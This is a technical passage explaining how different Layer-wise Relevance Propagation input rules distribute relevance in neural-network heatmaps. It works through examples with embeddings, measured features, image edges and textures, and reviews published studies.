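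Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, likewise class LRP among the methods that set their own reference instead of letting the user choose it. They tested explanations on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a simple three-equation model of chaotic weather. Because the equations are known, they could calculate benchmark explanations without the network. They conclude that different families of methods address different questions, and that explanations can be furthest from the physics where the forecasts are best.

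The w-squared rule measures from a separate root point for each neuron rather than from zero. For the grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the nearest root point is (0.333, 0.583, 0.417) for neuron A from the earlier examples and (0.583, 0.333, 0.417) for neuron B. The heatmap combines both comparisons, so no single image can serve as its baseline.

A w-squared heatmap cannot explain, for example, why 2022 is warmer than the late nineteenth century, because it always divides the whole output of 15.4°C and cannot isolate the 1.3°C difference. A better approach is to subtract the 1850–1880 map from the inputs, adjust the biases, and keep the basic rule, so that each first-layer contribution measures a departure from that map. Ignoring the input value makes more sense when the data have no meaningful reference point.

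### Word embeddings

Networks that process text usually turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learned in training. Montavon and colleagues give embeddings as an example of a space that people cannot interpret directly. A single coordinate has no agreed meaning, so people usually add up the relevances of a word's coordinates and highlight the word.

The individual values in an embedding are arbitrary. If we rotate the whole embedding space, or reverse the sign of one coordinate for every word, and change the weights to match, the network still computes the same function. Montavon and colleagues recommend the w-squared rule for inputs that can take any real value, so it is an obvious candidate for embeddings.

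Suppose a filter covers two neighbouring words, each represented by two coordinates. Its weights are (1, 2) for the first word and (2, 0) for the second, so the squared weights add up to 5 and 4. The w-squared rule therefore gives the words 5/9 and 4/9 of the filter's relevance, whatever the words are.

The basic rule uses the words. If the embeddings are (1, 1) and (0.5, −3), the first word contributes 1 + 2 = 3 and the second contributes 1 + 0 = 1, which gives shares of 3/4 and 1/4. If the second word's embedding changes to (−0.5, −3), its contribution becomes −1:

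| Second word | Filter's sum | Basic rule | w-squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −3) | 4 | (3, 1) | (2.222, 1.778) |
| (−0.5, −3) | 2 | (3, −1) | (1.111, 0.889) |

Here the filter has no bias and its relevance equals its sum. In the second row, the w-squared rule gives positive relevance to a word that lowers the sum. The rule can show that the filter responded to this pair of words, but not which word caused the response. A small position error within a filter's window hardly matters for an image, but it can matter in a sentence, where the neighbouring word may be "not".

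The basic rule also works well with the arbitrary coordinates. A word's total contribution is the sum of each coordinate times its weight, and rotating the coordinates and weights together doesn't change this sum. Rotation doesn't change the w-squared rule's word totals either, because they depend only on the sum of squared weights for each word.

The z-plus and box rules do not have this property. In the first example, all the weights are zero or positive, so the z-plus rule gives the same shares as the basic rule, 3/4 and 1/4. If we flip the sign of the second coordinate throughout, the weight of 2 becomes −2 and drops out, and the shares become 1/2 and 1/2. If every coordinate lies between −3 and 3, the box rule gives the first word a share of 0.632. If we then rotate the axes by 45 degrees and widen the bounds to ±4.243, so that they still contain every allowed embedding, the share falls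 to 0.536. Setting a range for each coordinate is arbitrary for embeddings, though it is natural for pixels.

The basic rule depends on the position of the origin. Adding the same list of numbers to every embedding, and adjusting the biases to match, changes the basic rule's heatmaps but not those of the w-squared rule. In text, the origin often has some meaning, because many networks pad short sentences with all-zero embeddings, so that zero means there is no word. The basic rule gives this padding no relevance, whereas the w-squared and flat rules give it a share of the relevance of every filter that overlaps it.

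Montavon and colleagues mention that researchers have successfully used the basic rule with a small added constant to explain text classifiers. They also describe a test that deletes words by setting their embeddings to zero. If a filter stays active, deleting a word lowers the filter's sum by exactly the amount the basic rule assigns to that word, so this kind of test inherently favours the basic rule.

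### Layers that process each word separately

In many language models, the choice of input rule does not change which words are highlighted. A transformer's first linear layers process each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so no rule that conserves relevance can change a token's total, just as none can change a patch's total in an image.

Suppose two neurons take a token's embedding as input and have relevances of 3 and −1. The token's total relevance is 2 under the basic, w-squared, box and flat rules, regardless of the embedding's values and the neurons' weights. The rules differ only in how they divide this total among the embedding's coordinates, which nobody can interpret. Relevance that passes through a skip connection around the layer also returns to the same token.

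Apart from the exceptions already noted for patches, the layers above the embeddings determine which words stand out, and the basic rule is as good as any other for the embeddings themselves.

Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time. Each neuron combines the current word with a summary of the earlier ones, so its rule has to divide relevance between the two. If the w-squared rule is applied at every step, this division depends only on the weights. For example, if the current word accounts for half of each neuron's total squared weight, the last word receives 1/2 of the relevance, the word before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8 and so on, even if the first word was decisive.

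### Features with units

Tables of measurements raise another difficulty, because the size of a weight depends on the unit of its input. The neuron in the running example has weights (2, −1, 1), so the w-squared rule gives its first input a share of 4/6, or 0.667. Suppose this input is a length in millimetres. Recording it in centimetres makes every value ten times smaller, so its weight must rise from 2 to 20 for the neuron to compute the same function. The first input's share then rises to 400/402, or 0.995.

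Using a unit ten times smaller instead reduces the weight to 0.2 and the share to 0.02. A suitable unit can produce any share between zero and one. The problem comes from choosing the nearest root point, which requires a distance that adds squared millimetres to squared degrees and so has no physical meaning.

The usual remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ_i. The weights then become w_ij σ_i, and the w-squared rule becomes

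$$q_{ij} = w_{ij}^2 \sigma_i^2$$

If an input's unit of measurement changes, its weight and standard deviation change in opposite directions and q stays the same. Inserting the standard deviations into the formula also corrects the rule for a network trained on unstandardised data, without retraining. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the q values add up to the variance of the neuron's sum, so an input's share is the fraction of that variance it causes.

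An image has few channels, but a climate map can hold thousands of separate measurements, so one must decide which values to standardise together. For a second network, which counts long bands of moist air called atmospheric rivers, Mamalakis and colleagues used one mean and one standard deviation for each variable across the whole map. The alternative is to standardise each place separately. Suppose that temperatures vary by 3°C at one grid point and by 0.5°C at another, and that a neuron gives both the same weight per degree. With one standard deviation for the whole map, the w-squared rule gives the two points equal relevance. With separate ones, it gives the first point 97% of their combined relevance. Standardising separately takes into account how much each place usually varies, whereas using one standard deviation treats a degree as equally important everywhere.

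### Bounds from observed data

Standardising the features removes the effect of their units, but each feature's share of the relevance still does not depend on its value. The box rule can take the value into account if its bounds are each feature's lowest and highest values in the training data. With these bounds, recoding a feature, for example by changing its unit, does not change the result.

For example, let a neuron have a weight of 0.1 per degree Celsius for temperature and −0.02 per hectopascal for air pressure, with a bias of 19.5. At 20°C and 1,000 hPa its activation is 2 − 20 + 19.5 = 1.5. In the training data, temperature ranges from −10 to 35°C with a standard deviation of 8°C, and pressure ranges from 980 to 1,040 hPa with a standard deviation of 10 hPa. The following table gives the relevance of temperature first and pressure second, in three combinations of units:

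| Rule | Celsius and hPa | Kelvin and hPa | Celsius and Pa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (−0.17, 1.67) | (4.72, −3.22) | (−0.17, 1.67) |
| w-squared | (1.44, 0.06) | (1.44, 0.06) | (1.50, 0.00) |
| w-squared, standardised | (1.41, 0.09) | (1.41, 0.09) | (1.41, 0.09) |
| Box, observed bounds | (1.18, 0.32) | (1.18, 0.32) | (1.18, 0.32) |

Changing from Celsius to kelvin moves the zero point, which changes the sign of the basic rule's relevances. The w-squared rule is unaffected by that change, but it assigns almost no relevance to pressure when the unit is the pascal. Each of the last two rules gives the same relevances whichever units are used. Their results differ because the box rule reflects that 1,000 hPa is well below the highest pressure on record, which favours this neuron.

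Observed bounds depend on the two most extreme values in the data, which are often errors. If someone entered −99 for a missing temperature, the lower bound drops from −10 to −99 and the relevance of temperature rises from 1.18 to 1.41. Using the 1st and 99th percentiles as bounds avoids this, but some ordinary values then lie outside the bounds and can receive negative shares.

New data can also fall outside the old range. At −15°C, the temperature's q value would be −0.5. One could replace such values with the nearest bound when calculating the shares, which would give the temperature no relevance. That is sensible for a neuron that responds to warmth. But if many inputs need this correction, the training data no longer represent the new inputs, which is a more urgent problem than the heatmap.

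### An example from smartphone sensors

*Interpretable Deep Learning for the Remote Characterisation of Ambulation in Multiple Sclerosis* (Creagh, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) used LRP on recordings of people walking. The 97 participants, 73 of whom had multiple sclerosis, carried a smartphone during two-minute walks. The network received 2.56-second segments with four channels, three for the directions of acceleration and one for its overall strength. It had to distinguish healthy participants from those with mild or moderate disability.

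Creagh and colleagues standardised the signals to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They used the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule with a constant of 0.01 in the fully connected layers. They name no separate rule for the raw signal. Their formula for the convolutional layers multiplies each value by the positive weights, although a signal with a mean of zero must sometimes be negative.

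In the example of a healthy participant, the heatmap highlights the individual steps, especially in the vertical acceleration and the overall strength of acceleration. For participants with moderate disability, it highlights steps that coincide with rapid disturbances in the signal. These are plausible signs of the disease, but steps are also when acceleration is furthest from its average, so a rule that multiplies by the standardised value would emphasise them to some extent even if the layer above had spread its relevance evenly over time.

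The findings have some independent support. In an earlier study, the same group designed features by hand, and the most useful ones measured similar properties of the signal. Creagh and colleagues say they evaluated the heatmaps only by eye.

Repeating the last propagation step with the w-squared rule would be an easy check. If the steps still stand out, the layer above must have concentrated its relevance there. The flat rule would show the timing equally well, but it would give all four channels the same relevance, so the directions could not be compared.

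### Weights that cancel noise

In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) raise a more basic objection to relying on weights alone. An input can have a large weight without containing any information about the answer, because the weight may only remove noise that another input has picked up.

They describe the data as a mixture of a signal s, which the neuron should detect, and disturbances n, which it should ignore:

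$$x = a\,s + A\,n + \varepsilon$$

The list a, called the pattern, describes how each input changes when the signal changes. A describes how the inputs change with the disturbances, and ε is random noise. To recover the signal, the weights must satisfy two conditions:

$$w^{\top} a = 1, \qquad w^{\top} A = 0$$

The second condition makes the weights depend on the disturbances as well as the signal, so the weights and the pattern can point in quite different directions.

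Suppose one light sensor measures a lamp plus daylight, and a second measures only the daylight. Then x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the lamp's brightness and n is the daylight, and a neuron with weights (1, −1) recovers s. The pattern is (1, 0), because the lamp affects only the first sensor. If s = 2 and n = 3, the inputs are (5, 3) and the activation is 2.

| Rule | First sensor | Second sensor |
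|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | −3 |
| w-squared | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 |
| Box, range 0 to 10 | 0.833 | 1.167 |
| Pattern | 2 | 0 |

The w-squared rule gives half of the relevance to a sensor that the lamp never reaches, and the box rule gives it more than half. The basic rule's relevances include the daylight, so if the daylight rises to 6, they become 8 and −6, although the lamp and the neuron's output have not changed.

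The difference comes from the root points. The nearest root point is (4, 4), where the lamp is off and the daylight is 4. Switching off the lamp without changing the daylight would give (3, 3). Both are possible inputs, but only the second removes the signal and nothing else. Kindermans and colleagues therefore propose choosing the search direction from how the data vary instead of from the range of the inputs. Inserting this direction, called the pattern, into the general formula gives q_ij = a_ij w_ij.

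On this view, every rule contains an assumption about the data. The basic rule corresponds to a pattern proportional to the input, which would be correct if the data contained no noise. The w-squared rule corresponds to a pattern proportional to the weights. Kindermans and colleagues add that noise tends to decrease in the higher layers of a network, so the basic rule is safer there than near the input.

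### Rules that learn the pattern

Kindermans and colleagues propose two new rules. One of them, the w⁺ rule, extends the w-squared rule to all layers by leaving out inputs whose value is zero. Applying it to pixels would bring back the problem that zero-valued pixels get no relevance. For the image (1, 0, 0.5) in the running example, it gives relevances of (1.6, 0, 0.4), the same as the basic rule.

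The other rule estimates the pattern from training data by measuring how each input varies with the neuron's sum z_j. (In layers that follow a ReLU, a version called a⁺ also leaves out inactive inputs.) For data with a mean of zero, an input's share is

$$\frac{w_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, z_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}$$

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this share equals w_ij²σ_i² divided by the variance of the sum, which is the w-squared rule for standardised inputs. The objection therefore has no force against standardised w-squared shares when the inputs vary independently. Neighbouring pixels and nearby sensors rarely do.

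The learned rule no longer guarantees positive shares. If the second sensor's weight were −0.5, the neuron would remove only half of the daylight. With equal variances for lamp and daylight, the estimated shares would be 1.2 and −0.2.

Kindermans and colleagues tested their rules on handwritten digits with a network that had one hidden layer of 200 neurons, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the pixels. Without noise, the basic rule gave very crisp heatmaps, partly because the background pixels were zero. As the noise increased, its heatmaps got worse, while those of the new rules changed much less. The w⁺ rule gave positive relevance to the whole image. The a⁺ rule concentrated on the centre, where the digits differ, and often gave more relevance to the dark areas beside a stroke than to the stroke itself.

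They judged the heatmaps by eye and call this evaluation preliminary. The stability is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule that doesn't multiply by pixel values avoids copying their noise into the heatmap, and so looks steadier whether or not it highlights the right pixels.

PatternAttribution, a later method from the same line of work, learns the pattern from the training examples that activate the neuron. Mamalakis and colleagues included it in their benchmark of circles and squares. PatternAttribution passed the shift test, but its correlation with the true contributions was only about 0.4, and it gave positive relevance to shapes that counted against the decision. But the images contained no added noise for the weights to cancel, so the benchmark did not test the situation that motivated the method.

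One can also argue that the second sensor should receive some relevance, because without its reading the neuron would output a brightness of 5 instead of 2. An engineer who wants to know which sensors the system depends on should see both in the heatmap. But the w-squared rule would mislead someone who wants to know where the lamp's light falls, because that person should see only the first sensor. The objection is therefore strongest in scientific work, where people read heatmaps as evidence about the world and not just about the network.

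## How the input rule shapes edges, textures and even areas in a heatmap

An input rule can only divide relevance that has already reached the first layer's neurons. If none of the neurons covering a patch of the image holds any relevance, the patch stays blank under every rule.

Some neurons hold no relevance because they are inactive. For example, an edge filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) and no bias subtracts the left pixel from the right one. An even grey patch with values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) therefore gives a sum of zero, and the neuron has no relevance to divide among the pixels.

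Other neurons are active, but the layers above make little use of them. Montavon and colleagues applied the box rule to the pixels of several photographs. Their heatmaps mostly show little relevance on the horizontal lines above a cat's head, the wood pattern behind some matches and the grass behind a motorcycle. First-layer filters almost certainly respond to such patterns, so the higher layers must have sent them little relevance. In a photograph of a scooter on a busy street, however, the background received a lot of relevance. A different input rule could have moved that relevance by at most the width of a filter.

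The input rule therefore has little influence on which object stands out. It mainly affects what the heatmap looks like up close.

### Both sides of an edge

Now place the edge filter where a dark area meets a bright one, so that its pixels are (0, 0, 1). Its activation is 1, and let its relevance also be 1. With pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Left pixel (black, weight −1) | Middle pixel (black, weight 0) | Right pixel (white, weight 1) |
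|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w-squared | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Box | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The basic rule assigns relevance only to the bright side of an edge, although the filter's activation depends on both sides. If the dark left pixel were white too, the activation would be zero. The w-squared and box rules give the two sides equal relevance.

The flat rule also assigns relevance to the middle pixel, although that pixel's weight is zero. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, some LRP rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output.

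In an image, the filter also moves along the row. With a stride of 1, two of its positions straddle the edge, and each has an activation of 1. Adding their relevances together gives:

| Rule | Black, one pixel from the edge | Black, at the edge | White, at the edge | White, one pixel from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w-squared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Box | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
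| Flat | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The flat rule's band is no wider than the box rule's, and it is brightest at the edge. With filters this small, the two heatmaps would be hard to tell apart at normal size. The basic rule's line is half as wide and lies entirely on the white side.

### The shade coded as zero

The basic rule gives a one-sided line because of how the pixels are coded. If the pixels run from −1 to 1, the same patch has the values (−1, −1, 1), and the weights become (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The basic rule then gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), the same as the box rule.

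More generally, let g be the shade that the coding represents as zero, measured on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For an edge between a darker shade d and a brighter shade b, the filter's activation is b − d, and the basic rule divides it like this:

$$R_{\text{dark side}} = g - d, \qquad R_{\text{bright side}} = b - g$$

At an edge between black and white, the basic rule gives a share g of the relevance to the dark side and 1 − g to the bright side. If white is coded as 0 and black as 1, g = 1 and only the dark side receives relevance. With ImageNet normalisation, g is about 0.485 in the red channel, so the edge looks almost symmetrical.

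Most edges in photographs have less contrast. If both shades are brighter than g, the darker side gets negative relevance. If both are darker than g, the brighter side does. The table gives the relevance of the dark side first and the bright side second:

| Edge | Basic, zero is black | Basic, zero is mid-grey (0.485) | w-squared | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) and white (1) | (0, 1) | (0.485, 0.515) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
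| Pale grey (0.7) and white (1) | (−0.7, 1) | (−0.215, 0.515) | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.069, 0.231) |
| Black (0) and dark grey (0.3) | (0, 0.3) | (0.485, −0.185) | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.231, 0.069) |

In the usual colours, the basic rule can draw a red line and a blue line side by side along an outline. Where a pale building meets a white sky, for example, both lines come from a single filter that responded to the difference between sky and wall, but a viewer might conclude that the sky supports the class and the wall counts against it.

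The box rule never produces a negative share here, but it gives a larger share to the bright side of a pale edge and the dark side of a dark edge, because those pixels are further from their least favourable values. Only the w-squared rule treats the two sides of every edge equally, because it does not use the pixel values.

### Strokes and the digit-pair experiment

The w-squared and box rules agree on the black-and-white edge because both of its outer pixels support the filter's activation. The two rules differ when a pixel reduces the activation. Suppose a filter with weights (−1, 2, −1), which detects thin bright lines, lies over the edge of a thick white stroke, where the pixels are (0, 1, 1). Its activation is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1.

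| Rule | Left pixel (black, weight −1) | Middle pixel (white, weight 2) | Right pixel (white, weight −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| w-squared | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Box | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The right pixel lowers the activation from 2 to 1. The box rule assigns it no relevance, because a white pixel under a negative weight already has the value that lowers the activation most. The w-squared rule assigns it as much relevance as the left pixel, which raises the activation. So the box rule assigns relevance only to pixels that match what the filter detects, while the w-squared rule also assigns it to pixels that don't.

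This helps explain a 2015 experiment in which Montavon and colleagues compared the two rules on pairs of handwritten digits. Each image was 28 by 56 pixels, with values from −0.5 (black) to 1.5 (white), and showed two digits side by side. The network had to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The other digit, between 4 and 9, was a distraction. The network had a single layer of 400 hidden neurons, each connected to every pixel, and its output was the sum of their activations.

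All the methods in the comparison put most of the relevance on the correct digit. The w-squared heatmaps were blurred and did not line up perfectly with the strokes. The box heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit and followed its shape. Sensitivity analysis, which squares the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, gave uneven heatmaps with considerable relevance at the empty border.

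One would expect this misalignment from fixed shares, because they make each w-squared heatmap a mixture of up to 400 patterns, one for each hidden neuron. The network learned these patterns from many people's handwriting and from shifted copies of the digits, so none is likely to match one particular "3". If a neuron has equal positive weights for a pixel on the stroke and a black pixel beside it, the w-squared rule gives both the same relevance, while the box rule gives the black pixel none.

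The box rule's effect is especially simple here because the images are mostly pure black and pure white. A pixel's q is usually either zero, when the pixel is at its least favourable value, or twice the size of its weight, when the pixel is at the opposite extreme. The box rule therefore keeps the parts of each neuron's pattern that agree with the image and removes the rest. Black pixels with negative weights count as agreeing, which probably explains why some blur remains around the strokes.

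Montavon and colleagues also found that the box rule spreads relevance over more pixels than the methods based on the nearest root point. This is partly because its shares depend on the size of the weights, not their squares. If two helpful pixels are equally far from their least favourable values and have weights of 0.2 and 0.05, the box rule divides relevance between them 4 to 1, while the w-squared rule divides it 16 to 1.

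A second experiment used a deeper network for the same task, with another 400 neurons above the first layer. It again applied the box rule at the pixels, and the heatmaps looked much like those from the smaller network. Sensitivity analysis became noisier with the added depth.

The paper's supplement compares these heatmaps with ones from older LRP rules. Some settings of the older rules produced negative relevance in the black areas of the digit images, probably because black is coded as −0.5 and multiplying that by a positive weight gives a negative contribution.

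The experiment shows the difference between the two rules clearly, but Montavon and colleagues judged alignment by eye, and the network was tiny even for its time. It was also fully connected, which is the worst case for the w-squared rule. In a convolutional network, each pattern is only as large as a filter, so misplaced relevance is off by a few pixels at most.

### Textures and even areas

Textures are harder to read than single edges, because neighbouring filters overlap. Suppose that an image has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between black and white, and that the line filter (−1, 2, −1) moves across them with a stride of 1. It has an activation of 2 wherever it is centred on a white stripe, and it is inactive on the black ones. If each neuron's relevance equals its activation, the stripes receive these amounts:

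| Rule | White stripe | Black stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, pixels from 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| w-squared | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| Box | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0.667 | 1.333 |

Depending on the input rule, the same prediction could produce a heatmap with bright lines on the white stripes, bright lines on the black stripes, or a plain area. The flat rule favours the black stripes because each one lies in two active windows, while each white stripe lies in only one.

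Real networks have many filters, and some of the differences average out. If the network also has the opposite filter, (1, −2, 1), with equal relevance, the w-squared, box and flat rules all give the stripes equal relevance. The basic rule still gives all the relevance to the white stripes. A heatmap made with the basic rule is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the light hairs in an animal's coat and not on the dark ones.

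In the interior of an even area, the choice of rule usually makes no difference. Suppose a filter responds to plain brightness, so it is active throughout the area, and its relevance is the same at every position. With a stride of 1, each pixel receives the filter's first share from one window, its second share from the next, and so on. The shares of a conservative rule sum to one, so every pixel ends up with the relevance of one neuron, whatever the individual shares are. Larger strides break this equality and can leave a grid pattern in the heatmap. The basic rule also gives an area no relevance if its shade is coded as zero.

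The input rule therefore matters most near edges and within textures, and a heatmap full of fine lines is weak evidence about what kind of feature the network used. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* compares heatmaps from a convolutional network and the older Fisher vector classifier, both trained on 20 classes of objects. It reports that both seem to rely more on hard edges than on texture, with the cutlery on a dining table as an example. This is plausible for the Fisher vector classifier, because its descriptors measure changes in brightness. But a convolutional network that recognises fur or wood grain has to build those textures from small edges, so its heatmap would consist of fine lines as well.

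Examining a hidden layer can show more directly what the network responded to. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) uses the flat rule in the first convolutional layer to smooth the heatmaps and the z-plus rule in the other convolutional layers. For one detected sheep, the heatmap marks the middle of the body and the head but doesn't show what the network responded to there. Explaining single channels of a hidden layer revealed that one of the two most relevant channels responded to bright fur and the other to a face seen from the front with the ears sticking out. The hidden layers still contain the texture information that the flat rule hides at the pixels.

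### The volcano close-up

Montavon and colleagues also examined what the box rule does to an edge in a real photograph. They used the rule to explain the "volcano" outputs of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, image classifiers trained for recognition contests in 2012 and 2014, and enlarged a small part of each heatmap. The full heatmap shows the volcano's outline, and the close-up shows relevance on both sides of it, in the sky and on the slope.

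They consider this correct because a network needs both sides of an edge to detect it, and the edge filter above supports their view. A narrow band of relevance in the sky along the outline is not evidence that the network uses the sky to recognise volcanoes, although a reader could take it that way and some networks do rely on backgrounds.

A filter that crosses an edge can pass relevance to any pixel in its window, so the filter's width limits how far the band can reach into the sky. CaffeNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide, so the limit is 10 pixels. With filters 3 pixels wide, it is 2. Relevance that extends much further than this must come from neurons that respond to something in the sky itself.

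The close-up also shows grids. Their spacing differs between the two heatmaps because the first layer has a stride of 4 in CaffeNet and 2 in GoogLeNet. Even the flat rule can produce such grids when windows overlap unevenly. The box rule probably adds to them where the image is close to mid-grey. The shares of relevance it assigns there barely depend on the pixel values, so each filter repeats nearly the same pattern at every step.

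In the supplement's comparison, the older LRP rules gave sharper heatmaps with weaker grids and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this to future work. The older rules were applied identically in every layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the input rule. They were also less dependable, since one setting that worked well for CaffeNet made GoogLeNet's heatmaps too sparse and produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits.

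### From fur to a region

In the first layer, the flat rule only softens fine detail. Applying it in more layers changes what the heatmap appears to explain. Kohlbrenner and colleagues demonstrated this with the image classifier VGG-16 and a photograph of a cat and a dog. They made three versions of the heatmap for each of two class scores, "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog".

When no layer uses the flat rule, the heatmap for "Tiger Cat" highlights the pattern of the fur. When the three lowest convolutional layers use it, a neuron in the third layer spreads its relevance over an area of up to 10 by 10 pixels, which is larger than many of the marks in a cat's coat. When all the convolutional and pooling layers use it, the heatmap is a coarse patch where the cat is.

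VGG-16's convolutional and pooling layers reduce a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 positions. If every one of these layers uses the flat rule, the heatmap is coarse because it depends only on the total relevance at each of the 49 positions. A single position can affect an area up to 212 pixels wide, but about two-thirds of its relevance stays within 28 pixels of the centre along each axis. The windows in this network overlap evenly, so each position produces a smooth patch without a grid pattern.

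Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that this version closely resembles class activation mapping, which scores each position in the last convolutional layer by how strongly its features support a class, then enlarges the small grid of scores to the size of the photograph. The flat layers replace the enlargement. Unlike class activation mapping, they can also pass on negative relevance, so the heatmap can show areas that count against the class.

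All three versions distinguish the cat from the dog, whereas four methods that apply a single rule throughout the network mark much the same areas for both classes. Using the z-plus rule in the fully connected layers as well would lose this distinction, as with the heatmaps that Sixt and Landgraf examined, and applying the flat rule in the lowest layers could not restore it.

The network and its prediction are the same in all three versions, so the coarse heatmap does not show that VGG-16 recognised the cat by its overall shape, and the fine one does not prove that every visible hair mattered. In the version without flat layers, the z-plus rule also handles the pixels, so the finest detail depends partly on how the pixel values are encoded. Kohlbrenner and colleagues mention that earlier studies used several flat layers to compare networks of different depths or to make heatmaps easier to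 read. Both are good reasons to use several flat layers, as long as the caption states how many.

The way a heatmap is displayed can also add detail that the heatmap lacks. Some figures in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* use a coarse heatmap to set the photograph's transparency, so that only the relevant areas remain visible. All the crisp edges in the result come from the photograph.

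### Dark animals and newer networks

CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 are now mainly of historical interest, and many current image models are vision transformers. If a transformer's patches do not overlap, the input rule affects only the detail inside each patch.

In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, to tell individual gorillas apart in photographs. They then used LRP to find the image areas that indicated an animal's sex. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the usual last step multiplies each value by its gradient, so black pixels received no relevance. As a result, the heatmaps of dark gorillas against brighter backgrounds were uninformative.

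Their solution was to measure each pixel relative to the mean colour of its own image. In the edge formula, this sets g to the image's average shade. If the average is 0.6, a black-and-white edge gives 0.6 to the dark side and 0.4 to the bright side, so the animal's side of the outline now has more relevance than the background.

Measuring pixels from an average shade also helps with uniformly dark fur. Suppose a neuron responds to darkness, with three weights of −1/3 and a bias of 1. On a black patch, its activation is 1. Multiplying each pixel by its weight gives zero, so the whole activation stays with the bias. Measured from an average shade of 0.6, each pixel receives 0.2, for a total of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is the neuron's activation for a patch of the average shade. The box rule, with no bias in the denominator, would distribute the whole activation among the pixels, giving each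 0.333.

The mean colour also has a drawback, because it depends on how much of the picture the animal fills. Nolting and colleagues used photographs that software had cropped around each gorilla. If a dark gorilla fills most of the crop, the average shade might be 0.2, and each black pixel in the example would receive only 0.067. The same fur would then look less relevant in a tight crop than in a loose one. The box rule avoids this, because its bounds are the same for every image.

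The choice of input rule could affect what researchers notice. In photographs of nursing female gorillas, some of the relevance for "female" fell on the infant. The model may have been using the infant as a shortcut, which would fail when no infant is present. Much of a young gorilla is dark, so a heatmap with black as its zero point might have hidden part of this evidence.

Even with the new reference, Nolting and colleagues found that many of their test heatmaps looked very similar. They traced this to the relevance at the start of the backward pass, which was nearly the same each time.

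The zero point also matters when comparing models. Nishankar and colleagues calculated heatmaps for ten architectures and prepared the photographs with each model's own normalisation, which is necessary for correct predictions. Their final step multiplies each pixel by a gradient. This gives zero relevance to black areas in a model that takes pixels from 0 to 1, and to mid-grey areas under ImageNet normalisation. Two models could therefore produce different outlines for the same object even if they used the object in the same way.

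They chose the gamma rule partly because they find the basic rule with a small added constant noisy at the pixel level. With their usual setting and pixels from −1 to 1, the gamma rule assigns 0.444 of the edge filter's relevance to the dark side and 0.556 to the bright side. The bright side gets slightly more because the rule amplifies positive weights, but this imbalance is much smaller than a change of zero point can cause.

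For patches that do not overlap, the flat rule produces uniform squares. Enlarging a grid of patch scores with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each score to every pixel in its patch, gives the same picture. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) explains that users of Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of class activation mapping, typically enlarge patch scores this way or with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring scores. Blending gives smooth, rounded shapes that look more precise than the squares but contain no more information. If such a shape seems to follow an animal's back, any match in detail smaller than a patch is a coincidence.

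### Comparing rules on one photograph

Nolting et al. and Nishankar et al. each handled the pixels in only one way, so their published heatmaps do not show how the box, w-squared and flat rules differ on the same transformer. Anyone can make this comparison, but it is easy to change more than the input rule by accident.

Zennit's tutorial applies two presets to a photograph of a lighthouse. One combines the flat rule for the pixels with the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers, and the other combines the box rule with the gamma rule. A difference between the two heatmaps could therefore come from the input rule or from the convolutional-layer rule.

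The tutorial's networks are also untrained unless the user loads the trained weights. With the default settings, VGG11 and ResNet18 both assign the lighthouse to the wrong class. Random filters still respond to contrast, so a heatmap from an untrained network can show the tower's outline. A recognisable outline therefore does not prove that the network or the rule is working well.

A fairer comparison keeps the trained network, the explained class and all the hidden-layer rules the same, and changes only the rule for the first layer. Zennit has a template that assigns the first layer its own rule. Using one colour scale for all the heatmaps also helps. If each heatmap has its own scale, a rule that concentrates relevance on a few pixels makes the rest of its heatmap look faint, even when the total relevance is the same across heatmaps.

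The following table lists what to expect from each rule in an image network:

| Rule | What it marks | Typical artefact | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pixels far from the shade coded as zero | One-sided edges, or red and blue lines side by side | A black object is irrelevant, or one side of an outline counts against the class |
| w-squared | Places where active filters have large weights | Blurred shapes that do not quite match the image | The network used something just beside the object |
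| Box | Pixels that match an active filter, often on both sides of an edge | Bands along outlines, and grids when the stride is large | The background next to an object is evidence in its own right |
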